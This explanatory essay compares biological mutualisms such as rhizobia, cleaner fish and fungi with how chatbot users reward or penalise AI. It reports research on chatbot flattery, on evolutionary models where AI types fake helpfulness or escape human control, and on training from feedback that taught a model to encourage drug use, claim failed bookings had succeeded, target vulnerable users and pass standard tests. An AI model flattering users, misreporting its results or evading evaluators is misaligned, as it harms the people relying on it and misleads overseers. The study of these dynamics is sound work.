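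Legumes also vary in how they control their bacteria. *Medicago truncatula*, a relative of clover, shuts down parts of the partnership and activates its defences against cheats (Chen, Raisin and colleagues, 2025, *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*). But *Stabilizing mechanisms in a legume-rhizobium mutualism* (2009) found that the plants it studied recognised good strains early on and did not detectably punish bad ones afterwards, so a host like that depends entirely on its initial choice.

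### Cleaner fish and clients that can leave

The cleaner wrasse *Labroides dimidiatus* is a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish, called its clients. It stays within a few cubic metres of reef and may have more than 2,000 interactions with clients a day. It prefers the clients' mucus to their parasites. Eating mucus harms the client, and biologists count it as cheating. A client usually jolts when bitten, so divers can estimate how often a cleaner cheats by counting jolts.

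Some client species roam over areas with several cleaners, while others live beside one cleaner and cannot go elsewhere. Bshary and Noë (2003), in *Biological Markets*, report that when a roaming client and a resident one arrived at the same time on an Egyptian reef, the cleaner served the roaming client first in 65 of 66 cases. In 21 of these the roaming client was the smaller fish, and smaller fish generally carry fewer parasites, so a preference for bigger meals does not fully explain the cleaners' choices.

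Roaming clients respond to how cleaners treat them. Long-nosed parrotfish typically returned to the same cleaner for 60% of their next inspections if it had served them, and for none if it had ignored them. After a cleaner bit them, they went to a different one about 90% of the time.

To rule out differences in how the clients taste, researchers offered captive cleaners two plastic plates carrying the same amount of food. If the cleaner started with the first plate, the second stayed available. If it started with the second, the researchers took the first away, just as a roaming client would leave. Within 20 trials, the typical cleaner was starting with the first plate 80% of the time.

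But being able to leave did not protect clients from bites. Among clients of similar size that do not hunt other fish, roaming and captive species jolted about equally often. Captive clients instead control cleaners by chasing those that bite them. Chasing takes effort and usually ends the inspection, but the cleaner typically doesn't bite during the next one. Predators hardly ever jolt, whether they roam or not, probably because they could eat the cleaner.

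Bshary and Grutter (2005), in *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism*, tested whether fleeing and chasing change what cleaners eat. They offered 24 cleaners plates with seven pieces of prawn and seven pieces made partly from fish flakes. Given a free choice, the cleaners took prawn for 91% of their first seven bites. They were then divided into three groups of eight. When a cleaner ate prawn, the plate moved out of reach in one group, chased the cleaner around the tank in another, and did nothing in the third. After six training sessions, cleaners in the first two groups ate less prawn than before, even from a plate that no longer reacted, while the untrained cleaners ate only prawn until it ran out.

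These consequences immediately followed each bite, and a wild client can feel when a cleaner cheats. Cleaners behave quite differently when the client can't react. When offered prawns and an anaesthetised surgeonfish with no parasites, most cleaners scraped at the fish.

Cleaner fish also cheat more when leaving is harder for their clients. Bshary and Noë describe unpublished observations in which fish of two roaming species jolted, a sign of cheating, about 20 times per 100 seconds when they visited in large schools and about five times when they came alone. A fish in a school probably stays because the others do, even if the cleaner bites it. People may likewise stay with an AI tool because their colleagues or friends all use it.

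A client may also stay because it needs the service. *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* points out that a client with more parasites can gain more by staying. Likewise, a lonely person has more to lose by leaving a companion app than someone with plenty of friends.

Cleaners can influence a client's decision to leave by stroking its back with their fins when it is about to go, including when it is fleeing from a bite. Soares, Côté and colleagues (2008), in *The cleaning goby mutualism*, suggest that this may let cleaners eat more mucus than the client would otherwise accept. The companion apps that answer a user's goodbye with a hint or a plea do much the same thing.

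### When enforcement weakens

In 2007 Kiers, Hutton and Denison grew six soybean varieties, representing 60 years of breeding, with a mixture of effective and ineffective rhizobia. According to *Impact of plant domestication on rhizosphere microbiome assembly and functions*, the newer varieties produced less seed than the older ones and fell further short of the benefit they could have got from the partnership. One plausible reason is that breeders selected plants in fertilised fields, where a plant that tolerated ineffective rhizobia lost little.

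This evidence is indirect, because seed yield does not measure whether a plant punished any bacteria. Breeding has also not had the same effect on every crop. *Positive Genetic Correlation Between Yield and Symbiotic Nitrogen Fixation in Pea* found that pea varieties bred after 1950 yield more than older ones and get at least as large a share of their nitrogen from bacteria. It did not test whether the newer varieties can still tell good strains from bad.

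AI could weaken its users' ability to tell good help from bad much faster than breeding weakened the same ability in the soybeans. A student who lets a chatbot do her mathematics gets less practice, which makes her less likely to notice its mistakes.

Weese and colleagues (2015) collected rhizobia from six fields in Michigan, each with one plot that had been fertilised with nitrogen for over two decades and one that had not. They then grew legumes with these bacteria in a greenhouse. Plants with rhizobia from the fertilised plots grew 17% to 30% less, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Long-term nitrogen fertilizer use disrupts plant-microbe mutualisms*. The same families of bacteria lived in both kinds of plot, so the researchers concluded that the bacteria themselves had evolved to be less helpful.

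Short experiments have found that legumes still favour good rhizobia when they have plenty of nitrogen, so weaker punishment of bad partners may not explain why the bacteria became less helpful. Fertiliser also makes other plants grow taller, which shades the legumes and leaves fewer of them. GEMS's *Untangling multiple ecological drivers of rhizobium evolution under nitrogen enrichment* describes an experiment designed to separate these causes. Jen Lau, who led the research with Katy Heath, told the LTER Network that it would take further experiments to find out whether the bacteria would become helpful again if people stopped fertilising.

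In AI, the nearest counterpart to a fertilised plant is a user who doesn't much need what the chatbot is supposed to provide. Someone who asks for an opinion on a poem that nobody else will read loses little from empty praise and has no reason to penalise it. But if she gives the praise a thumbs-up and the company trains on that rating, the chatbot may praise the plans of someone about to put his savings into a bad business.

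Enforcement also takes resources, and not every host has enough. Sørensen and colleagues describe a mathematical model by the biologist Steven Frank in which individuals can use resources to police their group. When some individuals have more resources than others, the well-supplied ones double what they put into policing and the poorly supplied ones contribute nothing. Checking a chatbot's advice takes time, knowledge and often another person to ask, and the people who rely on chatbots most may have the least of all three.

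### How partnerships end

Biologists have often assumed that mutualisms are fragile. Sørensen and colleagues call breakdown "ever likely" because each partner gains by investing less. In 2006 Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms investigated whether mutualisms do break down, using family trees of species to find partnerships that had ended. A mutualist can become a parasite, die out with its partner, or leave the partnership and live on its own. Sachs and Simms found that mutualists had become parasites relatively rarely, and that many different kinds of organism had gone back to living independently.

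When a partnership is abandoned, the host loses a benefit but is free to find it elsewhere. If the partner turns parasitic instead, the relationship continues and so does the harm to the host. A company can see abandonment in its churn figures, but those figures may not show parasitism, because a parasitic product may have excellent retention.

The largest count of partners abandoning a mutualism concerns plants and arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, which live in soil and supply phosphorus and other nutrients in return for carbon. The partnership is over 350 million years old. Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues (2018), in *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown*, used records on 3,736 species of seed plants and the plants' family tree to estimate when their ancestors had given up these fungi. They estimated about 25 losses. Plant lineages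 moved towards the partnership about ten times as readily as they moved away from it.

Almost all the lasting losses occurred in plants that had another way to get nutrients. Some had switched to different fungi or to nitrogen-fixing bacteria. Others had become carnivorous or parasitic, or had evolved dense clusters of fine roots that extract scarce minerals. Plants with neither the fungi nor a known substitute had all lost the fungi within the past 30 million years, which suggests that such lineages soon die out or regain the fungi. Some may also have undiscovered partners. AI users, too, can leave a bad product more easily if they have an alternative.

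The figure of 25 is a lower bound, since Werner and colleagues counted only plants that had given up every fungus of this kind. It is also little evidence about exploitation, because their method detects partnerships that ended and would miss a fungus that had become a burden but that the plant kept. The researchers accept that harmful fungi may have triggered some of the switches.

Breakdown looks more frequent within a single species. In 2020, Gano-Cohen and colleagues reported on 85 samples of rhizobia from wild legumes in California. Six formed nodules but did not help the plant grow, and another six formed no nodules. The bacteria's family tree suggested that they had lost the ability to help three or four separate times and the ability to form nodules five times. A strain that occupies a nodule and gives nothing back is a successful cheat only if it leaves more descendants than its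 helpful relatives, and the existence of such strains doesn't show that they do.

In a 2017 article, Megan Frederickson rejected the idea that mutualisms are on the verge of breakdown. She argued that they rarely turn into parasitism and that there is little evidence that cheating benefits the cheater. Theory had predicted that cheats would spread, and many biologists had treated this prediction almost as if they had observed it.

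Much other evidence supports her. The idle bacteria in Kiers and her colleagues' study did worse than the working ones. Jones, Friesen and colleagues found very few cases in which a supposed cheat gained at its partner's expense. Werner and colleagues cite studies of bacterial family trees in which mutualists seldom stopped being mutualists, and those that did were more likely to become free-living than parasitic. Parasites seem to become mutualists often. Of 42 groups of beneficial bacteria that Sørensen and colleagues discuss, 32 probably descended from parasites, nine began as mutualists, and the origin of one is unclear.

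If Frederickson is right, we should not assume that a helpful AI product will drift into exploiting people just because exploitation is possible. Its maker may gain most by keeping it useful, and a product that stops being useful may lose its users.

How far this applies to AI depends on why cheating rarely benefits the cheater. If helping a partner usually helps the helper too, AI companies may also do best by treating users well, even when users can't judge their products. If cheating fails because hosts detect and punish it, as the soybeans did, the biology is reassuring only where users can do the same. The evidence doesn't settle this, and each explanation is probably true of some partnerships. Even sanctions that work against cheats may not have evolved for that purpose. Sørensen and colleagues, citing earlier work by Frederickson, suggest that partner choice could have developed from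 feedback mechanisms that hosts already had.

The partnerships that biologists study are also the ones that survived, and many others may have failed early and left no trace. Sørensen and colleagues expect conflict to be greatest in new partnerships, before the partners have evolved ways to align their interests. People have been talking to capable chatbots for only a few years.

### Can people tell when a chatbot flatters them?

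A client fish can feel when a cleaner fish bites it. Knowing how often chatbots flatter people, and whether people recognise it, would help show whether chatbot users have a comparable signal.

Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what a user had done, and found that they did so about 50% more often than humans. The models came from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The researchers gave them three kinds of material:

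- **Requests for advice.** On about 3,000 personal questions, the models' rate of endorsement was on average 47% higher than that of people who had answered the same questions on Reddit or in advice columns.
- **Disputes with a verdict.** The researchers chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had ruled that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models cleared the writer in 51% of cases.
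- **Harmful actions.** Given more than 6,000 statements about actions such as deceiving someone or harming oneself, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time when they took a clear position.

Reddit voters are not an authority on right and wrong, and because the test used only posts they had condemned, the models could differ from them only by being more lenient. The models also had to judge these disputes without the qualifications they might normally add. The tests took place between March and August 2025, so current models may behave differently. Still, the models endorsed users at high rates on all three kinds of material, so the choice of posts is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

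Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes where Reddit readers had blamed the person but GPT-4o had not. Some read GPT-4o's reassuring reply and others read a version rewritten to agree with the Reddit readers. Those who read the reassuring reply rated themselves 62% more in the right and were 28% less willing to apologise or make amends. These effects were larger than in the live conversations, perhaps because it is easier to change someone's view of an imaginary quarrel than of their own.

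Participants also trusted the flattering AI more. Those who read about the imagined disputes rated both its competence and its moral character 6% higher, while those in the live conversations rated its competence 8% higher and its moral character 9% higher. Both groups also expressed more interest in using it again, by the same margin.

Some participants described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair", about as often as others described the critical version that way. Each participant talked to only one version, so none could compare them. In the live conversations, the flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. Users may find this omission harder to notice than a compliment.

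The effects did not vary noticeably with people's personality, attitude to AI or how much they used it. This gives some reason to doubt that experienced users are immune, but the experiments did not test people who had learned to look for flattery.

Some users do detect flattery and act on it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, searched a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT for posts on flattery and related subjects from the second half of 2025. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments, then read a selection closely to see how people detected flattery and what they did about it.

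Many users noticed wording such as "beautiful" or "perfect" in replies to ordinary questions. Others ran tests. One entrepreneur deliberately proposed bad business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all. Some users gave the same prompt to rival chatbots, and others asked the same question in different ways and noticed that the answer changed to match their tone.

Users who disliked the flattery responded with several forms of partner choice. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions, such as telling the chatbot to challenge faulty reasoning. Some people asked questions that didn't hint at the answer they wanted. Others skipped the compliments, moved to another chatbot, or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. Arguing with the chatbot worked less well, since one user complained that it told him he was correct whenever he pushed back. A client fish that chases a cleaner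 fish gets better service next time, but arguing with a flattering chatbot may just produce more flattery.

Some users did not want the flattery to stop. The researchers found positive feeling about flattery or related behaviour in about 10% of the discussion and negative feeling in about 9%. Some users said that affirmation had helped them through trauma, isolation or a mental health crisis. Another lost all motivation for a project after realising that ChatGPT's praise for it had meant nothing.

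We can't tell from these figures how many users detect flattery. The researchers searched for words associated with flattery, so they found people who were already talking about it, and they estimated percentages by counting words. People who post on a ChatGPT forum probably also know more about chatbots than most users do. Still, the study shows that people without technical training can detect flattery, at least if they know the subject or are willing to run a test.

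### Which harms are visible in time

How well users can protect themselves through their choices depends on which harms they can see when they rate an answer, renew a subscription or decide whether to come back. Some harms are obvious by then, but others appear much later or only to somebody else.

| Harm | When the user can notice it | What the user may do |
|---|---|---|
| Code that does not run | Within minutes | Ask again or try a rival |
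| Gushing praise | At once | Ignore it, change the settings or leave |
| A wrong train time | Within hours | Trust the chatbot less next time |
| One-sided advice about a quarrel | Perhaps never, unless someone offers another view | Rate it highly |
| Loss of a skill | At an exam, or when the AI is unavailable | Blame the exam, or rely on AI more |
| Less time with friends | Gradually, over months | Turn to the companion more often |

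The two cases differ in speed and also in how easily the user can identify the cause. The person who missed her train knows what went wrong and which product was responsible. Someone who has seen less of his friends for a year may have moved house, changed jobs and started using a companion app in the same few months. Even if he feels worse, he has no good way to tell how much the app contributed.

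If users penalise only the harms they can see, a company may also remove only those harms. Suppose people complain about compliments such as "beautiful question" but keep returning for one-sided advice. The company then has reason to drop the compliments and keep the advice. The chatbot would seem more honest, but its users would lose the easiest clue that it was flattering them.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might prefer a franker AI if someone made the flattery visible, much as they lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. A label, a warning or a second opinion might help, but a second chatbot is useful only if it doesn't flatter in the same way. Endorsement was so common across those 11 models that the woman who quarrelled with her sister could easily ask two of them, hear twice that she was right, and take the second answer as independent confirmation.

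## A model of when helping people pays an AI lineage

Users' ability to tell good help from bad affects the future of AI only if it changes which systems spread. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) work out how accurately people must reward helpful AI for natural selection to favour it.

Lo and Zhao's model follows lineages, each made up of many instances, or running copies that share weights and infrastructure. A generation is one cycle of training and release, lasting from a few months to a year. In each generation, an instance either puts all its resources, such as the revenue it earns, into producing successors, or spends a fraction c of them on a service to people. They call the first self-directed behaviour and the second alignment, which amounts to helping. Lineages differ in how likely their instances are to help, and they pass this trait on.

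Most generations are normal, but with probability p a shock hits all of a lineage's instances at once. The shock might be a flaw in the shared weights, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown. After a shock, instances leave successors only if people restore them or the lineage can restore itself.

People support some instances by rewarding them in normal times and restoring them after a shock. They support a helpful instance with probability s, called the targeting accuracy, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. At 90% accuracy, people support nine in ten helpful instances and one in ten self-directed ones. At 50%, they support both kinds equally often.

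| Average number of successors | After a shock | In a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful instance | sH + A | m(1 − c + sB) |
| Self-directed instance | (1 − s)H + A | m(1 + (1 − s)B) |

In this table, m is the number of successors a self-directed instance leaves in a normal generation without a reward, and B is the reward as a fraction of m. H is the number of successors that human restoration adds after a shock, and A is the number the lineage can then produce by restoring itself.

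### Why shared benefits do not count

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler supposed that machines would treat people kindly because their existence would depend on ours. Lo and Zhao find that dependence alone is not enough, because at 50% accuracy selection favours giving no help, however much people would gain from being helped.

Suppose one lineage's help makes people richer, and they spend some of the money on AI in general. Every lineage then grows faster, including those that didn't help. But helping slows the helpful lineage's own growth, so it loses ground to the others. The Price equation gives the same result, because a benefit that adds equally to every variant's successors adds nothing to the covariance between helping and spreading. Soil bacteria that help a plant they share with unrelated strains have much the same problem, since the other strains benefit too.

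A lineage therefore needs a return that its competitors do not get. In a normal generation, the table gives a helpful instance rB more in rewards than a self-directed one, where r = 2s − 1, and it pays c for helping. If

rB ≥ c

then helpful instances do at least as well in normal times and better after a shock, so selection favours lineages whose instances always help. Lo and Zhao compare this with Hamilton's rule in biology, by which selection favours helping a relative if the benefit multiplied by the degree of relatedness exceeds the cost. Accurate targeting takes the place of relatedness.

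### Help as insurance

Even if helping takes more from a lineage than the rewards return, the lineage may gain from helping sometimes. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a simple example in which one action is right in 80% of generations and another in the remaining 20%, and copies that take the wrong action leave no successors. A single copy does best by always taking the action that is right more often. But if every copy does this, the whole lineage disappears the first time the other action is right. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run divides its copies 80 to 20 between the two actions, although each copy is then right only 68% of the time. This reasoning comes from *The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011), which used it to explain why creatures from ants to humans hedge their bets.

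Lo and Zhao's central result is that helping can provide similar protection if people mainly restore the instances that helped. Suppose three lineages start at equal size and one of the next 50 generations brings a shock. Helping reduces an instance's reproduction by 10%, people restore all the instances that helped and no others, and no lineage can restore itself. The self-directed lineage grows fastest until the shock wipes it out. People restore every instance of the wholly helpful lineage, but its reproduction is 10% lower in each of the other 49 generations. If only 20% of a lineage's instances help, its reproduction is just 2% lower in a normal generation. That lineage loses four-fifths of its instances in the shock but ends up about 13 times as large as the wholly helpful one.

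When rB is less than c and accuracy is above 50%, selection favours this helpful share:

f* = p(1 + (1 − s)B) / (c − rB) − (1 − p)(1 − s) / r − (1 − p)(A/H) / r

A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. Lo and Zhao call the three terms hedge, leakage and substitution. The hedge is the value of helping as insurance, which rises when shocks are more frequent or when rewards cover more of the cost. Leakage is the effect of support that reaches self-directed instances by mistake, which gives them the insurance without helping. Substitution is the effect of the lineage's ability to restore itself, which makes human goodwill less valuable.

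The formula gives the following shares if shocks come in 2% of generations, helping costs 10%, and the lineage cannot restore itself.

| Targeting accuracy | Reward (B) | Helpful share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.08 |
| 85.5% or less | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 0.125 | 1 |

Restoration alone is a weak incentive. Even when people never make a mistake, only one-fifth of instances help, and below about 85.5% accuracy none do. Rewards in normal times have a much larger effect. At 90% accuracy r is 0.8, so a reward of 0.125 covers the cost of helping, and every instance helps however rare shocks are. (In this example about 0.103 would be enough, because the insurance makes up the difference.) When people judge less accurately, the reward needed to cover the cost rises, to 0.20 at 75% accuracy and 0.50 at 60%. At 50%, no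 reward is large enough.

A lineage can lose the incentive to help people even when it can replace only a small part of the restoration they provide. Without rewards, and with perfect targeting, selection stops favouring help once the lineage can restore about 20% as much as people can. At 90% targeting accuracy, the threshold is about 6%. A lineage might reach the threshold by investing in its own recovery, or because AI has become so common that people can restore only a small part of it.

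### Why people may stop checking

Finding out which instances help takes effort. Lo and Zhao divide people into those who evaluate AI carefully and those who support it at random. In the example without rewards, more than 71% of people must be careful before selection favours any help, even if their evaluations are always right. If they are right only 90% of the time, the threshold rises to 89%.

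Careless people also benefit when careful evaluation makes AI more helpful. If they benefit just as much, evaluation is a public good, like clean air, which people enjoy whether or not they help keep it clean. Careful people then do worse than careless ones, because only they spend effort on evaluation. In the model they leave fewer descendants and gradually die out, and AI stops helping. Evaluation can survive if careful people keep some of the benefit for themselves, but only if enough people already do it. The first few get nothing for their effort, because their support is too small a part of the total to make any lineage more helpful.

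People can stop checking chatbots by copying others who don't check. They don't inherit a habit of checking, and selection among families would take centuries. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate model in which users imitate successful users and developers imitate successful developers. Developers offer either a safe product, which costs more to make, or an unsafe one, and each check slightly lowers a user's payoff.

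In the simulations, when checking was easy for users, developers soon made only safe products. When checking was harder, there were cycles in which users stopped checking once developers behaved well, developers took advantage, and users started checking again. When checking was harder still, developers turned to unsafe products and users eventually stopped using AI.

Safe products remained in wide use only if penalties exceeded the extra cost of safety. With weaker penalties, everyone may settle on an unsafe product because it is still better than nothing. This would be exploitation, since the developer saves money and users get less than they would from a safe product.

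Users may not need to check the AI themselves. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) describes an earlier model in which users base their trust on how well regulators do their job. In that model, this leads to effective regulation and trustworthy AI, as long as regulation does not cost too much.

### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

People can also penalise AI that they judge to be self-directed, for example by denying it computing power or refusing to release it. Lo and Zhao measure the penalty as the fraction of its successors that a penalised instance loses. They leave out shocks and rewards and compare four types of AI. The first is self-directed, and the second really helps people. The third spends resources to look helpful and always passes the evaluation, and the fourth spends resources to escape human control altogether.

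In this example, an instance that only looks helpful leaves 85% as many successors as a self-directed one that nobody penalises, and an instance that escapes leaves 80% as many, whatever the penalty. Helping reduces an instance's successors by 10%, before any penalty. Evaluators misjudge 10% of the helpful instances and 10% of the openly self-directed ones. The table shows how many successors these two types leave, as a percentage of the same baseline.

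| Penalty | Helpful | Self-directed | Type that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.1% | 91% | Self-directed |
| 0.3 | 87.3% | 73% | Helpful |
| 0.9 | 81.9% | 19% | Looks helpful |

Helping wins only if the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. If the penalty is lighter, a self-directed instance loses less from it than it would by helping. If it is heavier, helpful instances that evaluators misjudge lose so much that looking helpful becomes the better strategy.

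Better evaluation widens this range. If evaluators misjudged only 5% of instances, helping would win at any penalty above about 0.11. But no penalty makes helping win if looking helpful takes fewer resources than helping, which may well be true for chatbots. Telling a user she was right in an argument with her sister takes no more computing power than suggesting she apologise, and she will probably prefer to hear that she was right.

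Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. In his model, AI systems design their successors and people decide which of them to run. If real capability and skill at deceiving evaluators both win a system more successors, selection increases both as far as it can. This result assumes, among other things, that the two traits evolve independently and that systems can sometimes preserve exact copies of themselves. A system that is both capable and deceptive seems closer to present chatbots than Lo and Zhao's separate types, since the same chatbot can repair a spreadsheet and flatter its user. Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective tests, which are easier to devise for code than for advice about a quarrel. These would remove the reward for deceiving people, although AI might still find ways to game them.

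Helping people remains an advantage only if the penalties for self-directed AI last. Lo and Zhao consider what happens if people stop penalising self-directed AI and support all AI at random. If helping leaves a lineage 5% smaller each generation than it would otherwise be, the size of a wholly helpful lineage relative to a self-directed one falls to about 8% of its starting value within 50 generations.

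### Weak points of the model

Nobody has measured the quantities in these formulas. Lo and Zhao know of no record of shocks from which to estimate p, and they describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. To see how much the results depend on these values, they drew 400,000 combinations from ranges they considered illustrative. Without rewards or self-restoration, selection favoured some help in 7.9% of the combinations and enough help to meet their condition for human survival in 2.4%. A reward of 0.20 raised the latter figure to 36.4%. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and are not probabilities of real outcomes.

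The insurance argument also assumes that instances act independently, so that some help while others do not. But a company that rewrites a system prompt changes every copy at once. Lo and Zhao therefore examine the opposite extreme, in which all of a lineage's instances do the same thing in each generation. Help then becomes all or nothing. In the example without rewards, their formula implies that always helping is better above about 99.4% accuracy and never helping is better below it. The reward condition still holds, so helping remains the better choice if rB ≥ c.

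The benefits of insurance also come slowly. In simulations of what happens after human control ends, the population typically took 600 to 2,200 generations to approach the share that selection favours. Even at three months a generation, that is 150 to 550 years.

The model allows only two actions, and neither describes flattery well. A flattering chatbot wins people's support by pleasing them, rather than neglecting them to copy itself. Pleasing them also lowers their targeting accuracy, which the main model treats as fixed. The type that looks helpful comes closer to a flatterer, but it appears only in the analysis of penalties.

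Lo and Zhao model the human side even more simply. They measure AI's effect on people by how fast the human population grows, without modelling how AI causes that effect. This measure can miss harm. For example, if an AI gives a woman bad advice about her sister, she may end up worse off without any change in how many children she has.

They also acknowledge that they leave out AI developers, although developers, not users, decide whether to restore a model or pay for its successor.

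### From lineages to a consumer market

Lo and Zhao do not apply their model to consumer products, so this paragraph extends their argument. The point about shared benefits carries over best, because it does not depend on shocks or independent instances. If a company teaches its users to recognise flattery, they become better customers for every honest chatbot, but only that company has paid for the lessons. It will profit only if enough people stay with it or join it as a result.

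In the reward condition, c can be read as the revenue a company gives up by serving its users better, and B as the extra revenue from a user who rewards it. Suppose a franker chatbot loses the company 10% of its revenue because some people use it less. If users recognise better service with 90% accuracy, frankness pays once B reaches 12.5%. At 60% accuracy, B has to reach 50%.

The model does not let accuracy fall below 50%, but users who prefer flattery may reward the less helpful chatbot more than half the time. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the flattering version. When accuracy is below 50%, r is negative, and larger rewards make the less helpful chatbot spread faster. A company could therefore have good reason both to improve its coding help, which users can check, and to make its personal advice more flattering.

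Whether evaluation is a public good depends on what the user is doing. Someone who compares two chatbots before subscribing gets to use the better one, so she has a private reason to be careful. If she carefully rates an answer that the company will use in training, she slightly improves a model that millions of people share but gains almost nothing herself. Unless someone pays for careful ratings, they are therefore likely to be scarcer than careful purchases.

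The insurance argument carries over less well. The closest equivalent to a shock is a scandal, because customers then decide whether to forgive the company. But a company with plenty of cash, or one whose chatbot comes installed on every phone, can survive without much goodwill, which is another form of substitution. Its managers may also see little point in giving up revenue every year to prepare for a scandal that might happen once in several decades.

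The exact limits on penalties come from invented numbers, but the reasoning also applies to companies. If passing an inspection costs a company less than treating its users well, a larger fine gives it more reason to pass the inspection, but not to treat users better.

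## Training on users' reactions

In Lo and Zhao's model, a generation lasts months because selection happens when people decide which lineages to reward or restore. A company can select much faster by training a chatbot on its users' reactions. After users react to its replies, the company adjusts the chatbot's weights to make replies like the popular ones more likely. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted chatbot.

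Training on users' reactions meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, even though replies have no offspring. Replies vary because a chatbot picks its words partly at random, each adjusted version of the chatbot resembles the last, and the kinds of reply that users reward become more common. A small difference in ratings can add up quickly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot takes the user's side in 20% of conversations about family quarrels, and that users give a thumbs-up to 60% of these replies and 50% of the franker ones. If the company trains each version to reproduce the mix of replies that earned a thumbs-up, the chatbot takes the user's side in 23% of these conversations after one round, 61% after ten and 91% after twenty.

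In real training, other reward signals, such as accuracy, may counteract this pressure, as the engineers in the earlier example did when they cut flattery in every successor.

### Fast signals and slow ones

A company can train its chatbot on any user reaction it can record. The choice of reaction matters because some come long before the user could know whether the chatbot helped.

| Signal | Typical delay | How a chatbot could earn it without helping |
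|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | Seconds | Flatter the user, or claim success after failing |
| Length of the session | Minutes to hours | Hint at something more to say |
| Return the next day | A day | Leave a conversation unfinished |
| Renewal of a subscription | A month to a year | Make the user dependent, or make leaving tedious |
| Later outcome, such as an exam grade | Weeks to years | Teach to the exam |

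Slower signals are generally harder to game, but developers can learn less from them about what the chatbot did right. A thumbs-up rates one reply, whereas a renewal may reflect hundreds of conversations, the price and whether the user remembered to cancel. Slower signals can also reward exploitation, since a user who can no longer manage without a chatbot will renew too.

Chai Research, whose app offers conversations with invented characters, published an early comparison of several signals in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers started with a version of GPT-J, a model with published weights, that had been fine-tuned on novels because fine-tuning on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. They trained a smaller reward model to predict how users would react to a reply. For each message, the chatbot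 wrote four candidate replies, and the app sent only the one the reward model scored highest. This was a very simple form of selection, since the chatbot's own weights stayed the same.

The researchers tested three reward models for 30 days, each on a separate group of new users, and compared these groups with one whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
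|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Selecting replies that kept people chatting lengthened conversations the most but improved retention the least. Selecting replies that people didn't reject improved retention about twice as much, while hardly lengthening conversations. This gives some support to OpenAI's view that return visits are a better measure of success than time spent. But Irvine and colleagues assumed that people came back because they enjoyed the chatbot, and did not measure whether it benefited them.

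Star ratings were less useful. Users gave the top rating, four stars, 84% of the time. A reward model trained to predict four stars had no clear effect on conversation length, while one trained to predict three or more stars lengthened conversations by about 10%. Avoiding replies that users disliked seems to have mattered more than finding the ones they liked most.

More data also made selection more effective. The gain in conversation length grew by about 11 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data. A company with many users can therefore learn more precisely what keeps them talking, whether or not it is good for them.

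The paper is rough in places, with a few results still marked "X", and GPT-J is very weak by current standards. It also doesn't show that selecting for engagement made Chai's chatbots manipulative. In De Freitas and colleagues' later tests, Chai pressured departing users to stay, but less often than the four other apps that did so. Chai may have changed its methods by then, and its rivals may have trained for engagement without publishing it.

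### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what repeated training on ratings might do when some users reward harmful replies. They used simulated users, played by other language models, in four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users described a temptation, such as drugs or violence, and gave good ratings if the chatbot encouraged them to give in.
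- In booking conversations, the chatbot tried to book something such as a flight, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings if the chatbot mentioned the error.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience, which could raise their ratings of the rest of the conversation.
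- In political conversations, users revealed their opinions and rewarded agreement.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version and trained it on those with especially good or bad ratings. They repeated this until ratings stopped improving. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because it does not need two answers to the same question.

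Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The model encouraged drug use and theft, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and agreed with political views, however extreme. Training had similar effects on several Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion weights.

Most people in therapy would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Those whose background suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot rewarded harmful encouragement, while those who came across as independent rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while advising everyone else properly. It could learn to do this without being told which users were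 gullible, from other differences in how they described themselves.

This strategy earns good ratings from everyone, so training on those ratings does not select against it. A company that read a random sample of 100 conversations would find about 98 good ones.

Standard tests did not reveal the problem. On two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, the trained models often scored about the same as the original model, even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful replies. When only 2% of them had, there was no difference. A model that misbehaves only with certain users can easily pass a test that doesn't include anyone like them.

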